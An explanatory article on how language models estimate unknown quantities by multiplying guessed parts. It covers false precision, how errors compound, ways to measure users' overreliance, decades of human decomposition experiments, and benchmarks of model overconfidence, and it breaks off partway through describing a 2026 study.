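# When Precise-Looking Guesses in a Model's Reasoning Make It Seem More Trustworthy Than It Is

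## What does it look like when a model calculates from guesses?

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for quantities that the models have not looked up and that perhaps nobody has measured. A model can still produce a number by splitting the quantity into parts, guessing a value for each part and combining the guesses with arithmetic. This method is called decomposition.

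Take a constructed example. A user asks how many e-bike batteries a city of 900,000 people discards each year. The model replies that 7% of residents own an e-bike, that there are 1.1 batteries per bike, that owners replace 18% of batteries each year, and that 35% of the replaced batteries go into the local waste. It multiplies:

900,000 × 0.07 × 1.1 × 0.18 × 0.35 = 4,365.9

It then answers that the city discards 4,366 batteries a year.

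The population is the only known figure in that product. The other four are intermediate estimates, meaning numbers that a model produces on the way to its answer, and here the model guessed them. Each guess has at most two digits of precision, but the answer has four, which is more than the guesses can support. Stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows is false precision. The model could have done the same multiplication and answered "a few thousand." *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that speakers use round numbers when they do not know the exact value, and that a non-round number such as 52 implies precision.

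### What a reader can check

A reader of the battery answer might ask whether the arithmetic is correct, whether the inputs are accurate, and whether the calculation includes the right parts.

The arithmetic is correct and takes a few seconds to check with a calculator. The inputs are harder to check. Verifying the ownership rate would take a survey or good sales data, and if the true rate were 3.5%, the answer would halve even though the multiplication was correct. The calculation also covers only batteries that owners replace, leaving out those scrapped inside old bikes and perhaps those of rental and delivery fleets. The 7% might also be a figure for households, in which case the model has multiplied it by the wrong population. Better values for the other inputs would not fix the omissions or the population error.

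So a correct multiplication is no evidence that the inputs are accurate or that the model chose the right quantities to multiply. The multiplication is also the only one of the three that readers can verify from the reply alone, and if they check anything, they will probably check that.

Real answers follow the same pattern. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) showed people photographs of jars along with estimates from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For a jar of chickpeas, GPT-4o assumed a height of 10 cm and a diameter of 6 cm, which gives a volume of 282.6 cubic centimeters. It treated each chickpea as a sphere 1 cm across, with a volume of 0.52 cubic centimeters. It divided the jar's volume by the chickpea's and answered 544, but the jar held 403.

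The arithmetic there is nearly right. Without rounding along the way, the same assumptions give exactly 540, so the extra 4 in 544 comes from rounding. A more serious error is that the calculation leaves no room for air between the chickpeas. GPT-4o did allow for air in its answer about a jar of jellybeans. That calculation assumed that the beans take up 65% of the space and gave 872, compared with a true count of 856.

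Misses like these can be compared by their error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 10 is wrong by a factor of ten. The chickpea answer has a ratio of 1.35 and the jellybean answer 1.02. With a 65% allowance, the chickpea estimate would have been about 354 and its ratio 1.14. Without the allowance, the jellybean estimate would have been about 1,342 and its ratio 1.57. Yet the two answers look much alike, since both use assumed dimensions and volume formulas to reach a three-digit count.

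A total can be accurate even when the guesses behind it are wrong, because overestimates of the jar's size and the bean's size can cancel out. These two answers also don't show how well GPT-4o estimates, because the researchers manipulated some of the recommendations to get a balance of good and bad advice.

### Traces, summaries and explanations

The working that a reader sees can take three forms. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. A summary of the trace is a shorter text that a reader may see instead. An explanation is text that supports an answer for a reader's benefit, whether or not it helped produce the answer, and a model can write one after reaching the answer.

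*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment on exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek R1, which shows its raw reasoning trace, solved the problems, and GPT-4o-mini summarized the traces. DeepSeek V3, which had no part in finding R1's answers, then wrote arguments that they were correct.

Developers who use the leading commercial models do not get the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the visible thinking text is always a summary written by a different model, and that newer Claude models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that OpenAI provides a summary on request but withholds the raw text, which it still does in later documentation that covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini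 thinking* likewise describes summaries as the only output from the model's thoughts. Some models that anyone can download and run are exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a convention for returning the full trace.

Suppose that in the trace behind the battery answer, the model tried ownership rates of 3%, 7% and 12% before settling on 7%. A reader of the trace would see that the model picked the figure from a wide range. A summary might keep only the 7%, and the list of multiplications in the reply almost certainly would. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking, but a passing doubt about one input may not count as a key idea. Even the raw trace may not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer.

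The distinction between trace and explanation hardly arises in the chickpea case, because GPT-4o wrote its steps and then its total in one reply, and that text served as both. A current reasoning model first works through the problem out of the reader's sight and then writes its reply, so the neat multiplication in that reply is an explanation rather than a trace.

### Measuring misplaced trust

Showing that a model seems more trustworthy than it is requires measuring both how trustworthy it seems and how trustworthy it is. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while reliance is a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior and notes that people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. *From Trust to Appropriate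 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that neither trust ratings nor the rate of agreement with a system can show whether reliance was appropriate. For example, someone who agrees with every answer will agree with many correct ones without relying on the system appropriately.

What is needed is a count of acceptances, split by whether the answer was right. Two ratios follow from it:

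Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The formula for false trust comes from Palod and colleagues, who also report the overreliance ratio under the name "misjudgment."

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. A reader who sees only the answers accepts 50 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. If the reader also sees the working, they accept 55 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones.

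| | Answer only | Answer with working |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 50 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 30 | 36 |
| Overreliance | 30/40 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% |
| False trust | 30/80 = 37.5% | 36/91 = 39.6% |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 60 | 59 |

Overreliance rises by 15 percentage points, but false trust barely changes because it depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. A reader who accepted all 100 answers would have a false trust of 40%, the model's own error rate, and one who accepted answers at random would average about the same. The reader who sees the working has a false trust of 39.6%, so they are hardly distinguishing good answers from bad ones. If the model were wrong only 5 times in 100, a reader who accepted everything would have a false trust of just 5% but an overreliance of 100%. Palod and colleagues therefore gave each participant four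 correct and four incorrect answers. They also warn that low false trust is not enough on its own, since a reader who judges every answer wrong never trusts a wrong one but also misses every correct one.

Studies can define overreliance differently, so the same behavior could produce quite different percentages. Raees and Papangelis's formula counts only the cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the model's wrong answer, and divides that count by all the cases where person and model initially disagreed. Bo and colleagues also exclude cases of initial agreement, but they divide by the cases where the advice was no better than the person's own answer.

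Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements are true, regardless of how a reader interprets them. If a well-calibrated model makes 50 statements at 90% confidence, about 45 should be true. If only 30 are, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The same test works for ranges, since about nine in ten of a model's 90% ranges should contain the true value. An answer of 4,366 with no range or stated confidence can't be tested this way. The reader has to infer the confidence from the form of the answer, and four digits may suggest that it is high.

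Another difficulty is that estimates are rarely just right or wrong. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for guesses within 10% of the true count. An answer of 544 chickpeas is wrong by that standard, but it would be right if any error ratio below 2 were acceptable. Whether relying on an estimate counts as overreliance therefore depends on how much error the researcher allows.

Weight of advice does not need a line. A person makes an estimate, sees the model's figure, and estimates again:

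Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the model's figure, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 1,000 batteries, sees 4,366 and settles on 3,000 has a weight of advice of 2,000/3,366, or 0.59. A value of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means they adopted the model's figure. Some published versions of the fraction are upside down. The measure becomes unstable when the first guess is already close to the advice. In the chickpea task, one person guessed 600, saw the advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped such outliers. They found that people moved at least slightly toward the advice in 79.7% of trials, more than halfway in 60.7%, and practically all the way in 32.7%, so the apparent amount of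 reliance depends on the cutoff.

A high weight of advice can make an estimate better or worse, depending on the person's first guess. If a jar holds 403 chickpeas, someone who first guessed 200 and then adopts the advised 544 reduces their error from 203 to 141, while someone who first guessed 350 increases theirs from 53 to 141.

### When higher trust is an error

The same goes for trust in general. Ibrahim and colleagues describe underreliance, or rejecting help that would have been good, as the opposite failure to overreliance. Suppose visible working had led the reader in the worked case to accept all 60 right answers and still only 30 wrong ones. Trust would have gone up, false trust would have fallen to 33.3%, and the reader would have been better off. Even in the table, the working led the reader to accept five more right answers, though also six more wrong ones. Whether that left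 the reader worse off overall depends on how much harm a mistake does.

The claim is therefore that, given the same answers, people accept more of the wrong ones when the figures look exact or the working is visible, without getting any better at telling wrong answers from right ones. This is narrower than the claim that people trust models more when they see numbers and steps.

Guessed figures make a model seem more trustworthy than it is only if three things are true. The inputs must be uncertain enough that the answer is often badly off, readers must take an exact figure as a sign of knowledge, and they must accept wrong answers more readily when they can see the working. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions one at a time, which doesn't show that the effects add up when combined. A line such as "assume that 7% of residents own an e-bike" might make a reader trust an answer of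 4,366 more, because there is a method behind it, or less, because the reader can see that it depends on a guess.

A direct test would give four groups the same estimate, either exact or rounded, with or without the calculation behind it. The jar experiment by Bo and colleagues used nearly the right materials, because participants saw real calculations from guessed dimensions. But all four groups saw the calculations, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing them made anyone more willing to believe the number.

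## How accurate is an answer built from guessed parts?

Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If the model's guesses for e-bike ownership and battery replacement are both twice the true rates, the answer of 4,366 batteries is four times the true number. If the replacement guess is instead half the true rate, the two errors cancel.

The answer's accuracy depends on how far off each guess is and whether the guesses tend to miss in the same direction.

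### How errors combine

Logarithms help here because they turn multiplication into addition. Let the error in each guess be the guess divided by the true value. Then:

ln(answer ÷ truth) = ln(error 1) + ln(error 2) + ln(error 3) + ln(error 4)

On this scale, a guess of twice the true value has an error of +0.693, and a guess of half the true value has one of −0.693.

Nobody knows these errors in advance, but each guess can have a range. Suppose three of the guesses in the battery example have 90% ranges of a factor of 2 either way. That puts ownership between 3.5% and 14%, the yearly replacement rate between 9% and 36%, and the share of replaced batteries entering the local waste between 17.5% and 70%. The number of batteries per bike is easier to guess, so its range is only a factor of 1.1 either way, or 1.0 to 1.21.

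If the errors are independent, knowing that one guess is too high gives no hint about the others, and the variances of the logarithms add. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread.) If the logarithms also follow a bell curve, every 90% range reaches 1.645 standard deviations to either side, so the ranges can be combined by squaring the logarithm of each range's factor, adding the squares and taking the square root.

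√(0.693² + 0.693² + 0.693² + 0.095²) = 1.204

Converting back from logarithms gives a factor of e^1.204, or about 3.3. Dividing and multiplying 4,366 by that factor gives a 90% range for the answer of roughly 1,300 to 14,600.

But one misconception can push several guesses the same way. A model that has read many enthusiastic articles about e-bikes might overestimate both how many people own one and how quickly the batteries wear out. If all four errors rise and fall together, none of them cancel. The logarithms themselves add, which is the same as multiplying the factors: 2 × 2 × 2 × 1.1 = 8.8. The range then runs from about 500 to 38,400.

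Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. The middle row of this table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors.

| How the errors relate | Factor either way | 90% range for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.3 | 1,300 to 14,600 |
| Partly correlated | 5.8 | 750 to 25,300 |
| All in step | 8.8 | 500 to 38,400 |

The true answer could fall outside even the widest range, since each guessed quantity has a one-in-ten chance of lying outside its own range. The widths are also assumptions, and if a model supplied them, its 90% ranges might contain the true value much less than 90% of the time.

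Correlated errors do less damage in a sum than in a product. If a model estimates the batteries discarded in each of five districts and every estimate is 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high. When the parts are multiplied, the errors compound. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two parts that are both 20% too high, which makes the product 44% too high because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With four such parts, the product would be more than twice the true value. A later review chapter, MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

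### How many digits of 4,366 mean anything?

Suppose first that each true value rounds to the guess. Then ownership is between 6.5% and 7.5%, batteries per bike between 1.05 and 1.15, replacement between 17.5% and 18.5%, and the waste share between 34.5% and 35.5%. Multiplying the low ends gives about 3,700, and the high ends about 5,100. So even with guesses this good, the first digit of the answer could be 3, 4 or 5.

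With the wider ranges and independent errors, the true figure has about an 85% chance of lying between 1,000 and 10,000, but only about a 12% chance of lying between 4,000 and 5,000, and about a 1% chance of lying between 4,300 and 4,400. A reader can learn little more from "4,366" than that the true figure probably has four digits, and "a few thousand" would have been enough to convey that.

The final 6 would be meaningful only if the answer were accurate to within half a battery, or about 0.01%. If the four guesses contributed equally and independently to the error, each would have to be accurate to within about 0.006%. For the 7% ownership rate, which implies 63,000 owners, that is a margin of about four people.

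The ranges also affect which single number is best. 4,366 is the middle value, so the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. But the range extends much further above 4,366 than below it, so the average over all the possibilities is about 5,700. A city planning its recycling capacity might want that average instead.

A better value for one input narrows the range only if that input was a large source of error. Looking up the exact ownership rate would reduce the factor for the whole answer from 3.3 to 2.7, but looking up the exact number of batteries per bike would leave it at 3.3. A model that gives a source for its least uncertain input therefore barely improves the accuracy of the total, although a reader might think the whole calculation is better researched.

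### Multiplied probabilities

Forecasts often have the same structure. Suppose a model says a battery recycling plant will open on time only if the city grants a permit, a bank approves a loan, a contractor is available, the grid connection works and the plant finds enough staff. If the model gives each step an 80% chance, the product is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. With 90% for each step the product is 59%, and with 70% it is 17%. Few people could defend 80% over 70% or 90%, yet the choice can change the forecast from unlikely to more likely than not.

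Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. A bank is more likely to approve the loan once the city has granted the permit, and a contractor is easier to find once the loan is approved. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given the steps before it, the product is 65%, about twice the first answer. A model that estimates each step separately and then multiplies will tend to get too low a number. The product will also be too low if the event can happen in a way that isn't on the list, such as the city opening the plant with temporary staff. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post on a discussion forum, cites two earlier essays for the claim that multiplying probabilities in this way reliably underestimates how likely events are.

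Random error in the individual probabilities also affects the final probability. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) derives an expression for how much of this error carries through and compares the result with the error in a direct guess. Whether breaking up the question reduces the error depends on the characteristics of the parts.

### Parts that are missing

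A range around a guess doesn't account for parts the model left out, such as the batteries that people scrap inside old bikes. If the waste contains as many of those as replaced batteries, the true total doubles, and both ends of the range for independent errors should have been twice as high, at about 2,600 and 29,100.

Ranges also leave out mistakes in units or powers of ten. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small language models estimated quantities by multiplying a short chain of factors. The researchers' prompt describes a dropped or extra factor of 10 as the most common failure. If the estimate in the battery example had dropped a zero, the true figure would be about 43,700, which is outside even the range for errors that all go in the same direction.

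One way to check an estimate is to make it again by a different route, as MacGregor's review recommends. For batteries, that could mean starting from sales of replacement batteries or from the weight that recycling centers collect. If the second route gives 40,000, at least one of the estimates is probably wrong. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both may rest on the same misconception. Asking several models has the same weakness if they make the same errors on the same questions, as the title of the 2026 paper suggests.

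### When decomposition helps people

A direct guess could still be less accurate. Suppose the 90% range for a direct guess at the number of batteries spans a factor of 10. Splitting the quantity into four guessed parts gives a narrower range if the errors are independent and each part's range is narrower than a factor of 3.2. If the errors all lean the same way, each part's range must be narrower than a factor of 1.8. So decomposition helps when people know the parts considerably better than the whole, and researchers have been testing since the 1970s whether they do.

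Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half of the students answered directly. The other half estimated the parts, which for the tobacco question included the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day, how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes and what share of the crop was exported.

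The researchers made 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate in nine and slightly worse in one. For tobacco, decomposition reduced the median error ratio from 103.2 to 2.1 in one group, from 18.0 to 7.4 in another and from 9.0 to 5.7 in the third. Across all groups, 64% of the direct answers about tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Decomposition had little room to improve estimates of the number of American families, because the direct answers already had a median error ratio of 1.3 or 1.4.

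The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high schools sent to a radio station in a contest. The answer was 66.5 million. Students who answered directly had median error ratios of 831 and 351 in the two groups that got the question. Decomposition reduced these to 148 and 185, but the estimates were still too inaccurate to be useful. One of the parts was the number of postcards the average participant wrote by hand, which was presumably about as hard to imagine as the total.

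MacGregor and Armstrong later admitted that the 1975 paper, as first published, gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, a thousand times too many. Its authors missed the error in proofreading, and researchers repeated the figure in other papers without questioning it. MacGregor and Armstrong tell the story to show how hard it is to think about very large numbers.

That difficulty is the basis of their own hypothesis. They expected decomposition to help with large, unfamiliar quantities, because it replaces a number that people have no feel for with several that they do. For other quantities they expected no such gain. They tested this on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon and who made 1,078 estimates in all. The researchers randomly assigned people to estimate ten quantities either directly or in parts. These are the average error ratios (geometric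 means, which keep a few huge misses from dominating):

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| U.S. presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the U.S. per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| U.S. bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the U.S., in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
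| Circulation of TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy, but that overstates it. For each quantity, they subtracted the error ratio of the decomposed estimate from that of the direct estimate, and the median difference is 19.78. Dividing the direct ratio by the decomposed one, as "20-fold" suggests, gives a median of about 4. The gains for the area of the country, auto accidents and wheat were statistically significant, but the gains for shoes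 and pants and the loss for TV Guide were not.

Among the four small quantities, decomposition improved only the estimate for the coin. The worst result was for Argentine immigrants, where direct guesses were off by a factor of 4.9 and estimates built from parts were off by a factor of 46.8.

### What went wrong with the immigrants?

MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions for decomposition to succeed. The quantity should be hard to estimate directly, people should be able to estimate each part with a smaller relative error than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions are better still because they offset each other.

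The immigrants question did not meet the second and third conditions. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors were not independent. The median guess for one part, the population of the United States, was wrong by a factor of 1.97, although the researchers had assumed most people would know it.

Decomposition made the estimates of immigrants less consistent. Among the direct estimates, the 75th percentile was 10 times the 25th, while among the decomposed estimates it was about 140 times. For the world wheat harvest, the only question that met all the conditions, decomposition reduced this ratio from about 2,000 to about 8.

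For auto accidents, the decomposed estimates were far more accurate on average than the direct ones, even though they agreed with each other less.

Based on these results, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest considering decomposition if a quantity is uncertain and probably has seven digits or more, and then running a small pretest to check whether people agree more closely about the parts than about the whole. If they don't, a direct guess is the better choice. MacGregor and Armstrong concede that the seven-digit threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also depends on the unit, since the same distance is a much larger number in inches than in miles.

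Decomposition did not make people more likely to get close to the true value, even where it removed enormous errors. Over all ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates were within 10% of the true value, compared with 9.0% of decomposed ones. People had expected 38.9% and 32.6% of their estimates to be that close, so they were overconfident with both methods, but slightly less so with decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work of decomposition reduced people's confidence. Someone who only reads a finished calculation doesn't do that work, and may not have the same doubts.

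### Experiments that found no gain

In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) tested decomposition on uncertain quantities from almanacs. They asked people for ranges as well as single estimates. Some people estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts the researchers had chosen, and some chose the parts themselves. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the ranges, and it made no difference who had chosen the parts.

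Decomposing did change the direction of the errors. People tended to guess too low when they estimated directly and too high when they decomposed. The true value was often above the 99th percentile that people gave when estimating directly, and often below the 1st percentile that they gave when decomposing. A modest tendency to guess each part too high would produce these overestimates, because the errors compound when the parts are multiplied. Averaging many people's decomposed estimates would not remove this bias, because the errors lean the same way.

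This result fits poorly with MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions. Henrion and colleagues report that they gave participants the true U.S. population, which removes one of the problems in the immigrants question, and that participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Evidently people can find the parts easier to estimate and still not estimate them accurately enough to improve the total.

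The results for probabilities are also mixed. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions. Instead of judging a statement directly, a student could judge how likely it was if a related event was true, how likely it was if that event was false, and how likely the event was. Probabilities calculated from these three judgments were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when students answered the same questions again.

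But the arithmetic in that method is different from the arithmetic in the recycling plant forecast. If the related event has a 60% chance, and the statement has a 90% chance with the event and a 40% chance without it, the result is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

This is a weighted average of 90% and 40%, so it always falls between the two. Kleinmuntz and colleagues credit the improvement to averaging, which smooths out random errors and pulls extreme judgments toward the middle. A chain of multiplied probabilities instead moves closer to zero with every step.

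Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closer to testing a chain of guesses in *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, a study of probability forecasts. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound ones, and also combined the same people's judgments of the separate parts into compound forecasts. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

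An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Burns and Pearl (1980) had 107 undergraduates answer yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they had blue eyes and whether their mothers did. Then 58 graduate students estimated the proportions. For each pair of questions, half of the graduate students estimated one set of proportions directly, such as the share of blue-eyed students with a blue-eyed mother. The researchers compared these estimates with figures calculated from a different set of proportions, which the other half estimated. The two methods were about equally accurate. They differed significantly in nine comparisons, and the calculated figure was better in five of them. Burns and Pearl warn that "dogmatic decompositions" that make a problem less simple can be worse than an unaided judgment.

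### Choosing the parts

In most of the successful experiments, the researchers chose the parts. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, two of the researchers and another professor looked for parts that people would know something about and that mattered about equally to the answer. Students who answered directly were free to make their own calculations, but few wrote any down.

*Structuring knowledge retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) tested how accurately people answered 16 questions, such as how many people work in U.S. hospitals, when given different amounts of help. One group received a complete calculation with blanks for their guesses. Another received the parts of the calculation without the rules for combining them. Two groups listed relevant factors themselves, and one of these also estimated each factor. A last group got no help. Accuracy generally improved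 with the amount of structure. The researchers point out that they had supplied the calculation, which people making estimates outside the laboratory have to work out themselves.

A language model has to choose the parts itself, because the user supplies only the question. There is little evidence on how well people do this. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who chose their own parts with 11 who received them. Those who chose their own did worse on both problems, but with so few people the differences were not significant. Henrion and colleagues found no difference.

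Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, tested a task closer to what the reader of a model's answer does. They gave people a wrong answer to an estimation question and asked whether it was too high or too low. After four questions, participants took lessons in building a calculation from facts they knew or could guess, then used one for each of four more questions. Most learned to write a usable calculation, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Lichtenstein and colleagues call the gain "unimpressive in size." They also found that a wrong fact in the calculation could seriously bias the result. So a reader who suspects that 4,366 is too high may not learn much from making their own rough calculation.

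### Is the method better, or just the extra thought?

People asked to work through the parts of a problem also think about it for longer. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argues that this undermines even the findings in favor of decomposition, because anything that made people think harder might have helped as much.

In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) had groups of four people discuss estimation questions in online chatrooms. In one experiment, with 240 people, the researchers told half the groups to share their first guesses and combine them, and the other half to split the problem into smaller pieces. The groups that split the problem made smaller errors, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically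 significant (p = 0.04). In an earlier experiment with 500 people and no such instructions, groups that split problems up more also had longer conversations, but conversation length didn't predict accuracy.

One of their transcripts shows how informal the process can be. A group had to estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. Someone compared it to a building of 20 floors, and 10 steps per floor gave 200. Another person thought 15 steps per floor was more realistic, which gave 300. That seemed too many, so the group compromised on 250, which neither calculation had produced. The true number is 206, so the first calculation was nearly right and the discussion made the answer worse.

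A third experiment, with 160 people, is less informative about someone working alone. Everyone was told to decompose the questions, half in groups and half individually. Those who worked individually improved on their first estimates by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and those in groups by 0.69. But nobody spent the same time alone on the questions without decomposing them, so some of the individuals' improvement may come from taking a second, longer look. The advantage of groups also has no clear counterpart when one model produces one calculation, because no second person can object to a guess such as the number of steps per floor.

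Reviewers disagree about how strong the older evidence is. In *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green list multiplicative decomposition among the methods with experimental support, and report that it reduced errors by an average of 42% across three studies. Their account of the method doesn't discuss the null result of Henrion and colleagues or the questions on which decomposition made the answers worse. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* reaches the opposite conclusion. It quotes a 2006 review that found surprisingly little research on the subject in 25 years, and notes that several of the positive results concern splitting sales records or similar data into trend and seasonal effects, which has little in common with multiplying the chances of a series of events.

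The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of estimate. The forum post is about forecasts of whether something will happen, where direct tests are indeed few and mostly discouraging. The large gains in the experiments came from estimates of quantities in the millions or billions.

### How much trust has the working earned?

If a model estimates a quantity like these by multiplying sensible parts, a reader has some reason to trust its order of magnitude more than that of a bare guess. Among the students who estimated tobacco production, those who worked through the parts were about a third as likely as those who estimated directly to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But across the experiments, decomposed estimates were no more likely than direct ones to be within 10% of the truth, so these results give no reason to trust the exact digits more.

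These results come from people, and models may do better or worse. A model is unlikely to get the U.S. population wrong by a factor of two, but it has to choose the parts itself, which could make its answer less accurate.

There is less reason to give extra trust to the battery answer than to the tobacco estimates. The battery answer is in the thousands, well short of MacGregor and Armstrong's seven digits, and as with the immigrants question, the calculation starts from a much larger population and has to cut it down. The model's population figure is at least accurate, and its ownership rate may be fairly accurate too if its training data covered surveys of e-bike owners. But the share of replaced batteries that go into the local waste is probably no easier to guess than the total, and a single part wrong by a factor of ten can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten, however good the other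 guesses are.

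## How good are models' own estimates, and does the working shown produce the answer?

Nobody knows how many batteries the e-bike city discards, so the model's guesses about it can't be scored. Researchers have instead tested models on questions with known answers, asking for a range with each estimate. In the published tests, the ranges contained the true value much less often than the models' stated confidence implied.

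### Ranges for order-of-magnitude questions

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from 1,000 questions set for Science Olympiad, a student competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only a power of ten, in that case 10¹³. The prompt allowed brief reasoning and then asked for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the model was 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% sure the answer lay between 10ᴸ and 10ᵁ.

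The score is the width of the range in powers of ten, plus a penalty if the range misses the true value, and lower scores are better. For each power of ten between the range and the true value, the penalty is 200 points at the 99% level and 20 at the 90% level. If the true value is 10⁶, a 99% range from 10³ to 10⁵ scores 2 + 200 = 202, while one from 10³ to 10⁶ scores 3. A model that is unsure therefore does best by giving a wide range.

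The models' ranges were much too narrow. On average, their 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the ranges were right. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the true value 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. The other two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, were also overconfident, as were several open models. All three commercial models were small, cheap ones from 2024 and 2025.

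Epstein and colleagues explain the flat line with a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has learned a reasonable spread of possible answers but uses only one slice of it in each response, as if that slice were the whole spread. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 99% of 65%, or about 64%, and a 90% range covers about 59%. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's results, but other assumptions might fit those results too.

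Another result suggests that the models' stated ranges leave out some of their internal uncertainty. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it might write. When the researchers built ranges from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities instead of asking it for ranges, the ranges contained the truth 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three levels. These wider ranges scored worse at the 90% level and better at the other two.

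### Correcting the ranges afterwards

A method called conformal prediction can repair ranges like these without changing the model. It works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers and ask the model for a 99% range on each.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth falls outside the range. If the truth is inside, the figure is zero or negative.
3. Sort these figures from smallest to largest and find the one that about 99% of them do not exceed. With 500 questions, it is the 496th.
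4. Add that amount to both ends of every new range.

If the figure in step 3 is three powers of ten, a range of 1,000 to 10,000 widens to 1 to 10,000,000. The corrected ranges contain the true answer at least 99% of the time on average, if the new questions resemble the old ones. In FermiEval, the correction brought the share of ranges containing the true answer close to the stated confidence levels, and improved scores by an average of 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

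Someone who asks a chatbot about batteries can't easily use this method, because it needs a set of similar questions with known answers. Its guarantee also holds only on average. Every range grows by the same amount, so the correction doesn't show which of the model's guesses were bad.

### Have stronger models improved?

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing guesses like "7% of residents own an e-bike". The researchers asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics about populations, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. They chose statistics that published sources don't state outright, so that a model would have to estimate them, and calculated the answers from survey data.

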